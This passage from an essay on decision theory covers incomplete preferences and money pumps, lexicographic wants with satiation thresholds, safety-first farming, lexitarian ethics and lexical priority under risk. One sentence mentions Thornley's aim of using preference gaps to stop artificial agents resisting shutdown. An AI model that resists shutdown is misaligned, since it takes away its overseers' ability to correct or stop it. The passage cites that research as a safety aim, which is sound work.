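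If the starting probabilities are unequal, the members can randomise. Suppose the agent starts with (4, 12) only a quarter of the time. The medicine member always waives its veto, and the music member waives its own with probability 1/3. The agent then still ends up with (3, 14) three quarters of the time, but gets (4, 13) instead of (4, 12) the other quarter. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable whenever some option is unranked against both a better and a worse version of another. Without such cases, a utility function can represent the preferences.

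### The Caprice Rule

Thornley replied that the veto is at fault. He proposed the Caprice Rule, named after Brian Weatherson's rule for agents with several probability functions. The agent should not follow a plan if another available plan has a result that is at least as good by all the agent's utility functions and better by at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the remaining plans. In the single-sweetening pump, the rule excludes keeping (4, 12) because (4, 13) is available. The agent makes the first swap, then either keeps (3, 14) or takes (4, 13). Neither result is worse than any other available result, and the agent's preferences are still incomplete.

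The rule can also handle the example with the random start. The agent has four plans, because it can keep or swap each of the two possible starting bundles. Always keeping gives averages of (3.5, 13) and always swapping gives (3.5, 13.5), so the rule excludes always keeping. The other two plans give (3, 14) and (4, 12.5), and the agent may choose either of them or always swapping. But it has to choose a plan before it knows which bundle it will start with. If it waits until it has seen the bundle, it may find swapping optional in both cases and decline each time, which is the plan the rule excludes.

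Thornley argues that an agent never has a reason of its own to complete its preferences. The rule protects an agent that foresees its options, and an agent that doesn't foresee them won't know that it missed anything. He grants that a far-sighted designer might still give complete preferences to a short-sighted agent, and Wentworth and Lorell's argument largely holds in that case.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) proves a more general result, starting from a choice rule by the philosopher Richard Bradley. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), Bradley argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, only that no cycle of "at least as good" comparisons contains a strict preference. His rule discards every option that is worse than another, and then any option that the agent regards as equal to a discarded one.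 Petersen applies the rule to plans and adds that the agent must not pick a plan that was worse than another at an earlier stage. He proves that if an agent with incomplete preferences follows the resulting rule, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and he extends the result to uncertain prospects.

A remaining worry is that such an agent will come to act as if its preferences were complete, because it sticks to its plans. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but either choice was permissible at the start. He also proves that if an agent keeps meeting options it had not thought of, there is a permanent limit to how many gaps in its preferences its past choices can close. A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule completes the preferences when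 the agent first chooses its plan. How much this matters depends on what the gaps are for. They may just be a fact about the agent's values, but Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), wants to use them to keep artificial agents from resisting shutdown.

### Weights, an order of priority, or agreement

An agent that wants to rank (4, 12) against (3, 14) can adopt weights or put one want first. It can also keep several utility functions and rank two options only when all of them agree. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, studies this last approach for lotteries:

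p ≽ q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where U is a set of utility functions and E_p[u] is the expected value of u under lottery p. The idea goes back at least to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Leonetti proves that if there are countably many outcomes, a preference over lotteries with finitely many prizes has such a set if and only if it is reflexive (every lottery is at least as good as itself), transitive, independent and continuous in a certain sense. If there are uncountably many outcomes, some preferences meet all four conditions and still have no such set. The medicine-first agent fails the continuity condition. Both it and the agreement rule can use the list (medicine, music), but one compares the entries in order and the other compares them all at once.

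The set can be narrow or wide. An agent might accept the formula 2x₁ + b·x₂ but know only that b is between 0.9 and 1.1. It prefers (4, 12) to (3, 13) because the first bundle scores higher at every weight in the range. It leaves (4, 12) and (3, 14) unranked because the first scores higher at 0.9 and the second at 1.1. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for decisions under uncertainty and obtains a convex set of expected utilities, much like the unbroken range of weights from 0.9 to 1.1.

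Agreement can produce a ranking where comparing outcomes one by one does not. Suppose the agent chooses between two gambles on a coin toss.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | (4, 13) | (3, 15) | (3.5, 14) |
| Gamble 2 | (3, 14) | (4, 12) | (3.5, 13) |

With b between 0.9 and 1.1, every utility function in the set gives Gamble 1 the higher expected value. But an agent that ranks outcomes only when one has at least as much of both goods has no preference between the gambles' results on heads or on tails. Bales and colleagues defend a principle that permits an action if, however things turn out, its result is not worse than that of any alternative. This principle permits Gamble 2. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss a similar principle together with stochastic dominance, which requires the agent to prefer a gamble that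 gives it the same chances of better outcomes. Stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer Gamble 1, which has an even chance of (4, 13) or (3, 15), while Gamble 2 has an even chance of (4, 12) or (3, 14). If the agent will face the choice many times, the case for Gamble 1 is strong, because in the long run the agent would almost certainly get more music and about as much medicine per toss. That argument doesn't apply to a single toss.

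The repairs lead to quite different purchases.

| Repair | (4, 12) against (3, 14) | Purchase with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights of 2 and 0.99 | prefers (4, 12) | (10, 0) |
| The same weights with logarithms | prefers (4, 12) | about (6.7, 6.6) |
| Medicine strictly first | prefers (4, 12) | (10, 0) |
| Agreement of all b from 0.9 to 1.1 | no preference | any bundle that costs 100 |

Weights with diminishing returns give the most sensible purchase, but they require an exchange rate that the agent may have no grounds for choosing. The agreement rule lets the agent leave the rate undecided, but it gives little guidance about how to spend the money, and the agent needs something like the Caprice Rule to avoid waste over a series of trades. An order of priority requires only a judgement about which want comes first, but the agent then buys no music unless it can have enough medicine.

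## Ordered wants that can be satisfied

An agent that puts medicine first and needs four units to be cured buys those four before anything else, then spends the rest of its money on music. Economists have combined priority with satiation since the nineteenth century. The combination means that the agent satisfies its most important want first but need not spend its whole budget on it.

To write the rule down, we give each want a threshold c, above which further gains no longer count. The agent compares bundles by the list

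(min(x₁, c₁), min(x₂, c₂), …, min(xₙ, cₙ)),

and the first entry that differs decides. Here min(x₁, c₁) is the smaller of x₁ and c₁, so it rises with the amount of medicine until it reaches c₁ and then stays there. A want without a limit has an infinite threshold. The comparison is lexicographic, so the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

If c₁ is 4 and music has no limit, the agent prefers (4, 0) to (3, 14), as it would if it could never have enough medicine. But it also prefers (4, 12) to (10, 0), because both bundles contain enough medicine and only (4, 12) contains any music. With 30 to spend, it buys three units of medicine and no music. With 100, it buys four units of medicine for 40 and twelve units of music for 60.

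### From Menger to Encarnacion

Carl Menger, one of the founders of utility theory, proposed an early theory of ordered wants that can be satisfied in 1871. *Utility*, an encyclopedia entry on the history of the concept, restates his scheme as axioms. A person has several general needs, each made up of concrete needs that arise in succession, and a definite dose of some good satisfies each concrete need. The person ranks all the concrete needs by importance. In Menger's table, the concrete needs within the first general need are rated 10, 9, 6, 5, 3 and 1, while those within the second start at 8 and those within the third at 7. The person therefore satisfies two concrete needs from the first group, one from the second and one from the third before returning to the first. Menger worked out only the case of a single good that satisfies every need, and his followers soon replaced his ranks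 with measurable amounts of satisfaction.

Georgescu-Roegen (1954), in *Choice, Expectations and Measurability*, returned to the structure of wants. Mayumi (1999), in *Studies on Georgescu-Roegen's Bioeconomic Paradigm*, describes four of his principles:

- Wants are irreducible. Bread cannot save someone who is dying of thirst.
- Each want is satiable.
- Wants are subordinated to one another, so a "higher" want appears only when the person has satisfied a more basic one.
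- Wants grow. When people come close to satisfying a new want, there is always another above it.

Mayumi complains that economists kept only satiability, in the form of diminishing marginal utility. Drakopoulos and Karayiannis (2004) explain in *The Historical Development of Hierarchical Behavior in Economic Thought* that standard theory replaced a hierarchy with the assumption that enough of one good can always make up for a loss of another.

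Wants can be irreducible without being ordered lexicographically, although Parton (1987), in *Lexicographic Wants in LDC Agriculture*, argues that people must order irreducible wants this way. Hunger and thirst are irreducible because neither bread nor water can replace the other, but this doesn't establish which want comes first. An agent that never ranks its wants against each other also has irreducible wants. The order comes from subordination, which needs separate evidence.

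Some of the evidence comes from environmental surveys, such as one from New England, cited by Mayumi, in which 67% of respondents agreed that people should preserve as much wildlife as possible whatever the cost. Respondents might choose differently, however, if they had to pay. As for the theory, Stahn (2006), in *Ordre lexicographique, besoins et préférences dans l'œuvre de Georgescu-Roegen*, finds that Georgescu-Roegen used lexicographic orders to attack the Archimedean axiom but never completed the argument.

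The Philippine economist Jose Encarnacion introduced the explicit threshold. According to Roumasset's *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (2023), Encarnacion showed in the mid-1960s that an agent can regard some level of a criterion as good enough and still have a complete ranking. Improvements above that level don't count, so all options that reach it tie on that criterion and the next one decides. Roumasset calls this satisficing, but the agent is still maximising, with a want that can be satisfied.

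### Spending and demand

At prices of 10 for medicine and 5 for music, the agent divides its income as follows.

| Income | Spent on medicine | Spent on music | Bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | (2, 0) |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | (3, 0) |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | (4, 0) |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | (4, 4) |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | (4, 12) |
| 200 | 40 | 160 | (4, 32) |

On a graph, spending on medicine climbs one for one with income up to 40 and is flat from there on. Spending on music is zero up to 40 and then climbs one for one. Each curve has a single kink. For any prices p₁ and p₂ and income m, the agent buys

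- m/p₁ of medicine and no music, if m is at most 4p₁;
- 4 of medicine and (m − 4p₁)/p₂ of music, if m is larger.

A poor agent therefore spends the same amount on medicine whatever its price, while a richer one buys the same quantity. *Utility* reports that early economists applied one or the other of these patterns to demand in general. Geminiano Montanari, writing in the 1680s, treated demand as a fixed quantity, and Richard Cantillon in 1755 treated it as a fixed sum of money. According to the entry, their views were partly excusable because most Europeans then could afford only basic needs.

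The rule also predicts that the price of medicine can affect how much music an agent buys, but the price of music never affects how much medicine it buys. If the price of medicine rises from 10 to 12, an agent with an income of 100 still buys four units of medicine, but its music purchases fall from 12 units to 10.4. These patterns would be easiest to find in the records of individual households, because when households have different incomes and thresholds, the kinks in their demand come at different points and total demand can look smooth.

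Roumasset applies the rule to heroin. After paying for subsistence, the addict buys heroin up to the amount beyond which they would overdose, and spends the rest on other things:

(min(H, Hmax), money left over).

Long-term users in Oakland, California, in the early 1970s typically had a minimum of one ten-dollar bag and a maximum of ten. A user at the maximum who has $60 would buy six bags, and one who has $150 would buy ten and keep $50. Roumasset reports that consumption varied enormously from day to day with income, especially income from stolen goods, whereas the stereotypical addict takes the same amount every day. This variation is consistent with the rule, but also with any other demand that rises with income.

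Much of ordinary demand theory still holds when preferences are lexicographic. Roumasset credits Richard Day and Sherman Robinson with showing that such preferences lead to well-defined demand functions. In *The Lexicographic Consumer Theory*, Encarnacion (1981) writes the consumer's choice as a nonlinear programming problem, maximising one quantity subject to constraints. With an income of 100, our agent maximises x₂ subject to x₁ ≥ 4 and 10x₁ + 5x₂ ≤ 100. Encarnacion finds that several standard results, including the Slutsky equation, have analogues under certain conditions.

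The Slutsky equation splits the effect of a price change in two:

change in xᵢ per unit rise in pⱼ = sᵢⱼ − xⱼ × (change in xᵢ per unit of income).

The substitution term sᵢⱼ is the change that would remain if the agent received just enough extra income to afford its old bundle. The other term is the effect of being poorer. When medicine rises from 10 to 12, the old bundle (4, 12) costs 8 more. If we give the agent 8, it buys (4, 12) again, so the substitution term is zero and the whole loss of music comes from being poorer. The agent that multiplies the two amounts starts at (5, 10) and needs 10 in compensation, but it then substitutes, buying about 4.6 units of medicine and 11 of music.

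When several goods can satisfy the same want, the agent can substitute between them. If two brands of medicine are equally good in every way, it buys the cheaper one. Encarnacion suggests that lists of utilities also make it easier to explain why consumers replace goods with similar ones of different quality. Suppose a plain pill costs 10 and a coated pill costs 15, and both cure equally well. The agent first wants four pills of either kind, then wants as many of them as possible to be coated. With a budget of 40 it buys four plain pills, with 50 it buys two of each, and with 60 it buys four coated ones.

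Now suppose the price of plain pills rises to 12 while the agent has 50. Four plain pills cost 48, which leaves 2 for upgrades that cost 3 each. If pills are divisible, the agent buys two thirds of a coated pill and three and a third plain ones. It buys more plain pills than it did at the lower price, which makes them a Giffen good. Ordinary theory also allows Giffen goods, but here a tight budget and an order of priority are enough to produce one.

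### Which thresholds allow a utility function

Fontini (2005), in *Probability and Uncertainty*, says Georgescu-Roegen was among the first to see that a complete ranking may have no real-valued measure. Capping a want doesn't remove the problem, because Debreu's argument still applies to the uncountably many amounts of medicine below 4.

A yes-or-no criterion is different. Suppose the agent first asks only whether a bundle contains at least four units of medicine, and then compares music. Its preferences have the utility function

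u = A + x₂/(1 + x₂),

where A is 1 if x₁ ≥ 4 and 0 otherwise. As in Zheng's formula for whole units, the music term is always less than 1. If the agent counts whole units of medicine up to four, we let A be that count.

Georgescu-Roegen's principle of subordination, taken literally, leads to yet another preference. If the want for music appears only after the agent has enough medicine, an agent with three units doesn't care about music at all and is indifferent between (3, 0) and (3, 5). This preference has the utility function

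u = x₁ if x₁ < 4, and u = 4 + x₂ if x₁ ≥ 4.

This rule counts medicine continuously, as the capped rule does, but music never breaks a tie between bundles with less than four units of medicine. Only bundles with at least four units need an interval of utility values to rank them by music, and they can all share one.

| How medicine counts | Utility function? | Buys with 30 | Buys with 39 | Buys with 100 |
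|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no at four units | yes | (0, 6) | (0, 7.8) | (4, 12) |
| Whole units up to four | yes | (3, 0) | (3, 1.8) | (4, 12) |
| Any amount up to four | no | (3, 0) | (3.9, 0) | (4, 12) |
| Any amount up to four, and music counts only from there | yes | (3, 0) | (3.9, 0) | (4, 12) |

The yes-or-no agent buys no medicine when it can't afford the full four units. That is sensible if a partial course does nothing, but a bad mistake if three units relieve most of the symptoms.

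The agents in the last two rows buy the same bundle at every income and all positive prices, although only one of them has a utility function. We could tell them apart by offering each one free music when it is short of medicine and can't resell the gift. One would be glad of the music and the other would be indifferent.

### When the agent has enough of everything

If music has a threshold of 10, an agent with a budget of 100 buys (4, 10) for 90 and has no use for the remaining 10. It then causes the same problems in markets as any other satiated trader, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer one use of the leftover money to another.

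Under Georgescu-Roegen's principle of growing wants, a person never satisfies every want, because a new one always appears. Mayumi treats the principle as specific to a culture and cites the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins on societies that regard a craving for wealth as a serious disease. A modeller can avoid the question by setting no threshold for the last want. Roumasset's addict has no threshold for his last want, leftover money, because it stands for everything else he might buy.

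Wants also recur. Four units of medicine may be enough for a month, after which the agent needs four more. If it can store medicine and ranks next month's supply above this month's music, it will buy eight units before it buys any music. An agent that ranked all its future medicine above any music might save for medicine forever. A threshold therefore has to specify a period as well as an amount, and the agent has to decide where to rank future needs.

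### Safety first in Philippine rice farming

Roumasset used thresholds to test a common explanation of why poor farmers use little fertiliser. According to this explanation, fertiliser raises average profit but makes profit more variable, so farmers close to subsistence avoid it for fear of losses.

In his model, a farmer has a disaster level of income, d, below which the consequences are especially severe. The family might have to sell its water buffalo, for example, and without the buffalo it might lose the land. Let F(d) be the probability that a farming technique leaves the farmer below d, and let α be a risk that the farmer regards as acceptable. The farmer compares techniques lexicographically by

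(1 − max(α, F(d)), expected profit).

Suppose α is 5%. A technique with a 3% risk and an expected profit of 500 ties on safety with one that has a 5% risk and an expected profit of 600, so the farmer chooses the more profitable one. He rejects a third technique with an 8% risk and a profit of 900. If every technique has a risk above 5%, he takes the safest. A farmer who maximised profit subject to a strict 5% limit would then have no technique to choose.

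A drawback of the cap on safety is that this farmer can violate the independence axiom, like the investor who tolerates a 1% chance of ruin.

The data came from 67 rice farmers in the provinces of Laguna and Albay in 1971–72. Roumasset calculated each farmer's disaster level per hectare from interviews. He added up household necessities, school expenses and urgent debts, then subtracted other income, savings, liquid assets and the emergency loans available at less than 100% interest. He estimated the distribution of profits from experimental yields and farmers' reports of crop damage. For each farmer, he then calculated the amount of nitrogen that would maximise expected profit and the amount that followed from the safety-first rule.

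The profit-maximising amounts explained 58% of the variation in how much fertiliser farmers used, and the safety-first amounts explained 53%. Adding the threshold made the predictions slightly worse because fertiliser made profits more variable without usually making disaster more likely. For farmers with disaster levels above 400 pesos per hectare, fertiliser reduced the risk of disaster. For those between 200 and 400, the safest amount was typically a little more than the profit-maximising amount. For those below 200, fertiliser increased the risk, but the profit-maximising amount was still safe enough.

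On average, farmers used roughly 17 kilograms of fertiliser per hectare less than the profit-maximising amount. Safety first can't explain this shortfall, because where the safety-first amount differed from the profit-maximising one, it was usually higher. The study is good evidence against fear of loss as the reason for low fertiliser use in this sample, but it is weak evidence about whether farmers put safety first, because the two amounts were often similar.

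### The lexitarian rule

Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026), in *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, apply ordered wants to a whole society. A social planner has several utility functions, perhaps one for health and nutrition and another for self-expression. She adds up the first function over everyone and prefers the population with the higher total. She adds up the second only if the totals tie. She may give some people a little less food to pay for other people's medicine, but she will never do so to pay for art classes.

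Unlike leximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, this rule allows trade-offs within a level. If the poorest person lives on 400 grams of rice a day, the lexitarian planner can accept cutting this to 390 grams to provide food for millions of others, while leximin forbids the cut however much food it would provide.

Rusonik and colleagues derive the rule from axioms. They describe a population by how many people are in each "position", such as being well fed. Two positions are comparable if enough people in either one are at least as good as a single person in the other. The planner's ranking must be complete and transitive, and adding the same people to two populations must not change how she ranks them. She must rank every population at least as high as an empty one. An Archimedean condition must hold, but only among comparable positions. A planner meets these conditions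 if and only if she follows the lexitarian rule. The levels of priority come from her rankings, much as Hausner's levels came from an agent's preferences over lotteries.

If each position describes a whole person, the planner might put well-fed people in a higher class than starving people. Space trips for the well fed would then add value within the higher class, so enough trips could outweigh letting one well-fed person starve. Rusonik and colleagues prevent this by letting each position describe a single need, so that each person occupies several positions. The planner then compares everyone's food before she considers anyone's space trips.

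The rule can include thresholds. The first utility function might assign 1 to each person who has enough of something and 0 to everyone else, with other needs and wants ranked below it.

### Choosing a threshold

For medicine, biology may determine how much is enough. Roumasset takes his disaster levels from household accounts, but compares choosing α to choosing a significance level in statistics, which is largely a matter of convention. Rusonik and colleagues want society to settle by consensus what counts as a need. They suggest asking, for example, whether some number of children losing their education would be worse than one child going hungry. The answers will differ between societies. Rusonik and colleagues note that many European societies regard health care as a need and that the United States does not.

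An analyst who picks thresholds after seeing people's choices can make the rule fit many patterns. Roumasset's test is informative partly because he calculated the disaster levels from debts and expenses, without using the fertiliser data.

Even a well-chosen threshold can seem too sharp. Our agent wouldn't go from 4 units of medicine to 3.99 for a thousand units of music, but it would go from 5 to 4 for a trace of music. Yet the hundredth of a unit just below 4 probably has much the same medical effect as the hundredth just above it.

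Some sharp thresholds are real, as when a family must either keep its buffalo or sell it. When a threshold is artificial, the harm depends on its form. Under the capped rule, an agent that mistakenly sets its threshold at 3.9 buys (3.9, 12.2) instead of (4, 12). This change is much smaller than the linear agent's, whose whole budget moved from medicine to music when a weight changed by 2%. A yes-or-no threshold is riskier, because the agent buys no medicine with 39.99 to spend and only medicine with 40.

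The yes-or-no form is worse still in public policy. Suppose one person has three units of medicine and another has one. A planner whose first priority is to maximize the number of people with at least four units would take the second person's only unit and give it to the first. If she instead added up each person's units, capped at four, she would be indifferent to the transfer. If her utility function also rose more slowly as people approached the threshold, she would oppose it. All three planners can be lexitarians, so lexitarianism alone doesn't determine whether a planner would make the transfer.

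Another remedy is to divide the want into stages, as Menger did. The agent might want three units of medicine, then four of music, then the fourth unit of medicine, then more music. The threshold at four units of medicine now matters less, since the agent would give up the fourth unit to avoid falling below four units of music. But this approach has more thresholds to justify, and each is as sharp as the original.

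A further, practical objection is that lower wants will never count, because two policies will never tie exactly on food. Thresholds help, since everyone who has enough food counts as exactly tied. Rusonik and colleagues add that a government can measure needs only roughly, so it may fund an opera with amounts too small to noticeably affect anyone's food. That reply is less secure, because many unnoticeable amounts can add up to a noticeable one. They also point out that a government may be unable to satisfy more basic needs any further. If more money for food would feed nobody else, the planner can pay for the opera without giving up anything she ranks above it.

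## When small probabilities decide everything

Suppose an agent needs four working units of medicine to be cured, and puts the chance of a cure first and music second. If every unit is certain to work and the agent has 100 to spend, it buys four units of medicine and twelve of music. Now suppose the pharmacy sells only whole units, and each has a 1% chance of being a dud, independently of the others. Four units leave the agent with a 3.9% chance of staying ill. A fifth lowers this to about 1 in 1,000, and a sixth to about 1 in 51,000. Even the tenth unit lowers it, from about 8 in 100 billion to about 1 in a trillion. So the agent buys ten units of medicine and no music, as would an agent that always wants more medicine.

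This agent would still be satisfied with a guaranteed cure. But no bundle it can afford guarantees one, so it never reaches the point where music matters.

### Why the lower want never decides

The example illustrates a general argument against strict priority:

1. The agent ranks options by their expected utility at the top level and considers the next level only if they tie exactly. (By Hausner's theorem, this is how an agent with strict priorities ranks lotteries if it satisfies independence.)
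2. Almost everything the agent can do changes the chance of the top good a little.
3. Probabilities can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so two options hardly ever give exactly the same chance.
4. So options hardly ever tie at the top level.
5. So the lower wants hardly ever decide anything.

The second premise is hard to deny. Walking to a music shop exposes the agent to traffic, and an evening spent listening to a record could have been spent looking for a better doctor. The agent may still listen to music if music is good for its health, but then it treats music as a kind of medicine.

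The third premise has exceptions. If two records are next to each other in the shop and cost the same, the agent may have no reason to think that either is better for its health. The lower want can then determine which record it buys, but not whether it buys one. An agent can't calculate its chances to twelve decimal places, but this only means that it doesn't know which option its preferences favour, not that the options are tied. If it can find out by giving up some music, it should.

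Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, applies the argument to charity. Derek Parfit suggested that no amount of lesser benefits could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Suppose a donor who agrees can either support an art school or help people whose lives are barely worth living. If we train and pay anyone at all to make art, there is some chance of a masterpiece, however small. That project could absorb all the money available for charity, so the donor should give nothing to the poor. (Parfit leaves open whether relieving great suffering matters as much as the best things in life, so Huemer assumes that the poor people in his example are not suffering greatly.)

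An agent with strict priorities can still choose between risky options. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith (2025) describes a doctor with three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease. The first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance and the third a minute chance. If we give death a utility of minus infinity on a single scale, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest. With two levels of utility, the drugs get −0.2, −0.01 and a number very close to zero at the first level, so the doctor picks the third, which is the correct choice here. The same reasoning becomes a problem when choosing the safest option means giving up a great deal of everything else.

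### Everyday risks

The main reason to think that the Archimedean axiom describes people who put life before convenience is that they still take small risks with their own and other people's lives. In Martin Smith's example, a friend feels a headache coming on and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. Most of us would drive, despite a tiny chance, say 1 in 10 million, that the drive will kill someone. Let a death have utility (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1). The drive then has an expected utility of (−1/10,000,000, 0), and staying at home has (0, −1). An agent with strict priorities would stay at home, even if the drive could cure a million headaches.

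This doesn't show that most of us have no strict priorities, since we may ignore risks that small, or might stay at home if we thought about it properly. But it makes it harder to defend the common view that no number of headaches could outweigh a life. Suppose a risk of 1 in 10 million is worth taking to cure one headache, whatever other risks people take. If 100 million people each make such a drive, the chance that at least one of them dies is over 99.99%. Someone who approves of every drive seems committed to accepting at least one almost certain death to cure 100 million headaches.

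Huemer accepts this conclusion and recommends giving every consideration a finite weight. If the certainty of violating a requirement counts against an act with weight W, a probability p of violating it counts with weight p × W. The drive is then worthwhile if a death is less than 10 million times as bad as a headache. Under this rule, the weight changes smoothly with the risk, and rights and lives can still count for a great deal. But the rule gives up the judgement about deaths that are certain to occur, which made strict priority attractive.

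### Cut-offs on probability

An advocate of strict priority could instead say that a risk has priority only if it is large enough. Huemer sets out three options for someone who thinks that a higher reason always outweighs a lesser good:

- Any positive probability of violating the higher reason outweighs the lesser good. This makes the lesser good idle.
- Only certainty outweighs it. This makes the priority idle, since hardly anything is certain.
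- Any probability above some cut-off t outweighs it, while below t a large enough amount of the lesser good can win.

The third option is the most natural, but it faces a problem when an agent performs more than one risky act. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Smith and Jackson (2006) consider a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. We can save them only by shooting the skier, and we don't know whether he is causing the avalanche on purpose. Suppose that morality absolutely forbids intentionally killing an innocent person, that the skier counts as innocent if he is acting unintentionally, and that the cut-off is 10%.

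Now imagine two such skiers on different slopes, each threatening ten people and each with an independent 8% chance of being innocent. The rule permits us to shoot the first, and it permits us to shoot the second. But if we shoot both, the chance of killing at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.92 × 0.92 = 15.4%,

which is above the cut-off. The rule therefore permits each shooting and forbids the pair.

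Huemer turns this into a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The "whether or not" clauses matter because some acts interfere with each other. For example, a bomb-disposal officer can safely cut either the red wire or the blue wire, but cutting both sets off the bomb.

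Cut-offs can also make two acts right together when each would be wrong on its own. Suppose you have $20,000 to give away, and two artists each need $10,000 to continue working. Each has an 8% chance of producing a masterpiece, and the cut-off is 10%. Neither gift is worth making on its own, because the money would do more good among the poor. But the two gifts together have a 15.4% chance of producing a masterpiece, which outweighs any benefit to the poor.

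An agent that ranks complete plans can't violate these principles. If doing A is better whether or not the agent does B, and doing B is better whether or not it does A, then doing both is better than doing only one, and doing only one is better than doing neither. Doing both is therefore the best plan. This argument requires only a transitive ranking of the four plans, which an agent with strict priorities has. The paradox comes from applying a cut-off to each act separately.

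### Applying the cut-off to everything the agent does

We could apply the cut-off to the agent's combined risk. Shooting the second skier would then be acceptable only if the agent had not shot the first, so the "whether or not" clause would be false and the principle would not apply. Huemer objects that this fails for policies that cover many acts. Suppose the cut-off for punishing an innocent person is 1%, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of the cut-off. This standard is far stricter than any real court's. Yet over a million convictions at close to that level of risk, the courts will almost certainly punish someone innocent, so the rule forbids the policy.

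It is also unclear whose acts should count towards the total. If everyone's acts count, each conviction makes the next one harder to justify, and juries must soon demand near certainty. If only the agent's own acts count, one jury may convict at a 95% probability of guilt, while another needs 99% because its members have already convicted someone who had a 4% chance of being innocent. Members of the same jury could also need different standards.

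Another response is to give priority only to something the agent can be certain about. The doctrine of double effect does this by forbidding people to harm the innocent intentionally, while sometimes allowing harm that they foresee but don't intend. A bomber pilot who can't be sure whether a bomb will hit civilians may still be sure that he doesn't intend it to. Huemer agrees with Smith and Jackson that even this is doubtful, since people may have unconscious intentions. A more serious problem is that the pilot may intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. He still needs to know how probable innocence must be before the prohibition applies.

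### What one person can object to

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend cut-offs by arguing that if the prohibition rests on what each individual is entitled to object to, we shouldn't add up risks to different people. A skier has a decisive objection only if his own chance of being innocent is above the cut-off. Each skier's chance is 8%, which is below it, so we may shoot both. The same reasoning permits a criminal justice system that is sure to punish some innocent people, as long as no one person faces too great a risk.

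Huemer grants that this is progress but points out that two acts can also impose risks on the same person. If each act carries an independent 8% risk of violating her rights, each is permissible alone but the two together are not, so the paradox returns. He thinks such cases are less troubling because they are rarer.

He considers his next example more damaging. A soldier in a just war can end it in one of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it costs. With a cut-off of 10%, the rule treats them as follows.

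| Tactic | Risk to any one innocent person | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | no |
| Bomb a building of 500 people, who have a 10% chance of all being non-combatants | 10% | yes |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million non-combatants | 10% | yes |

If only the first and third tactics are available, the rule requires the soldier to destroy a city, killing a million innocent people for certain, rather than take a 10.1% chance of killing one. A defender could reply that large groups may object collectively, even if no member's own risk is above the cut-off. That would rule out the third tactic, but it would also bring back the total risk that the individualist reply was supposed to exclude. The individualist reply is therefore much better at explaining why we may impose small,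 scattered risks than at ranking serious ones.

### Ignoring remote possibilities

Robert Nozick raised the problem of risk for natural rights in 1974, and later critics extended it to many other moral theories. Lee-Stronach (2018) argues in *Morality Under Risk* that the source of the problem is structural. It depends on whether a theory's considerations are sufficiently measurable and comparable, not on whether the theory ranks life, liberty or something else first.

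An earlier paper, Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017), uses decision theory to defend strict priorities. Martin Smith describes the proposal as combining several levels of utility with a probability cut-off below which the agent may ignore an outcome. Both philosophers allow the cut-off to vary with the stakes. In Smith's version, the agent first sets aside every outcome whose probability, given the act that leads to it, is below the cut-off. The agent then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they total 1, calculates expected utility at each level and compares the results lexicographically.

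If the cut-off is 1 in 5 million, the agent may ignore the 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident on the way to the pharmacy. The drive then has an expected utility of (0, 0), which is higher than the headache's (0, −1). A certain accident would still outweigh any number of headaches. Smith keeps the ignored outcomes in the model in case new evidence makes them more likely. He claims only that an agent is entitled to ignore them, not that it must.

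The difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Smith imagines 10 million identical-looking pills, of which ten are poisonous and the rest cure headaches. You are about to give your friend one at random. If we count poisoning as one outcome, its probability is 1 in a million, and you may not ignore it. If we count each poisonous pill separately, each of the ten outcomes has a probability of 1 in 10 million, and you may ignore them all.

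If we group equally bad outcomes together, the rule would forbid you to hand over a pill in the original case but allow it in a case where more lives are at risk. Suppose that one poisonous pill would kill one person, another two people, another three and so on. These outcomes are not equally bad, so we must separate them, and each then falls below the cut-off. If we instead divide the outcomes as finely as possible, each harmless pill must also count as a separate outcome. All 10 million outcomes then fall below the cut-off, leaving nothing from which to calculate an expected utility.

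Lee-Stronach avoids this collapse by comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome of the same act. The agent can never ignore the most likely outcome, so at least one outcome always remains. Smith objects that we can still change which outcomes the agent ignores by subdividing some outcomes but not others.

Smith's own solution is to ignore outcomes only if they would be sufficiently abnormal, in the sense of requiring special explanation. A fatal accident on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need an explanation, such as brake failure. Randomly picking the only poisonous pill from a pile of a billion would not. Dividing an abnormal outcome can't make all of its parts normal, nor can dividing a normal one make them all abnormal. He proves that the rule's recommendations become stable once the division is fine enough.

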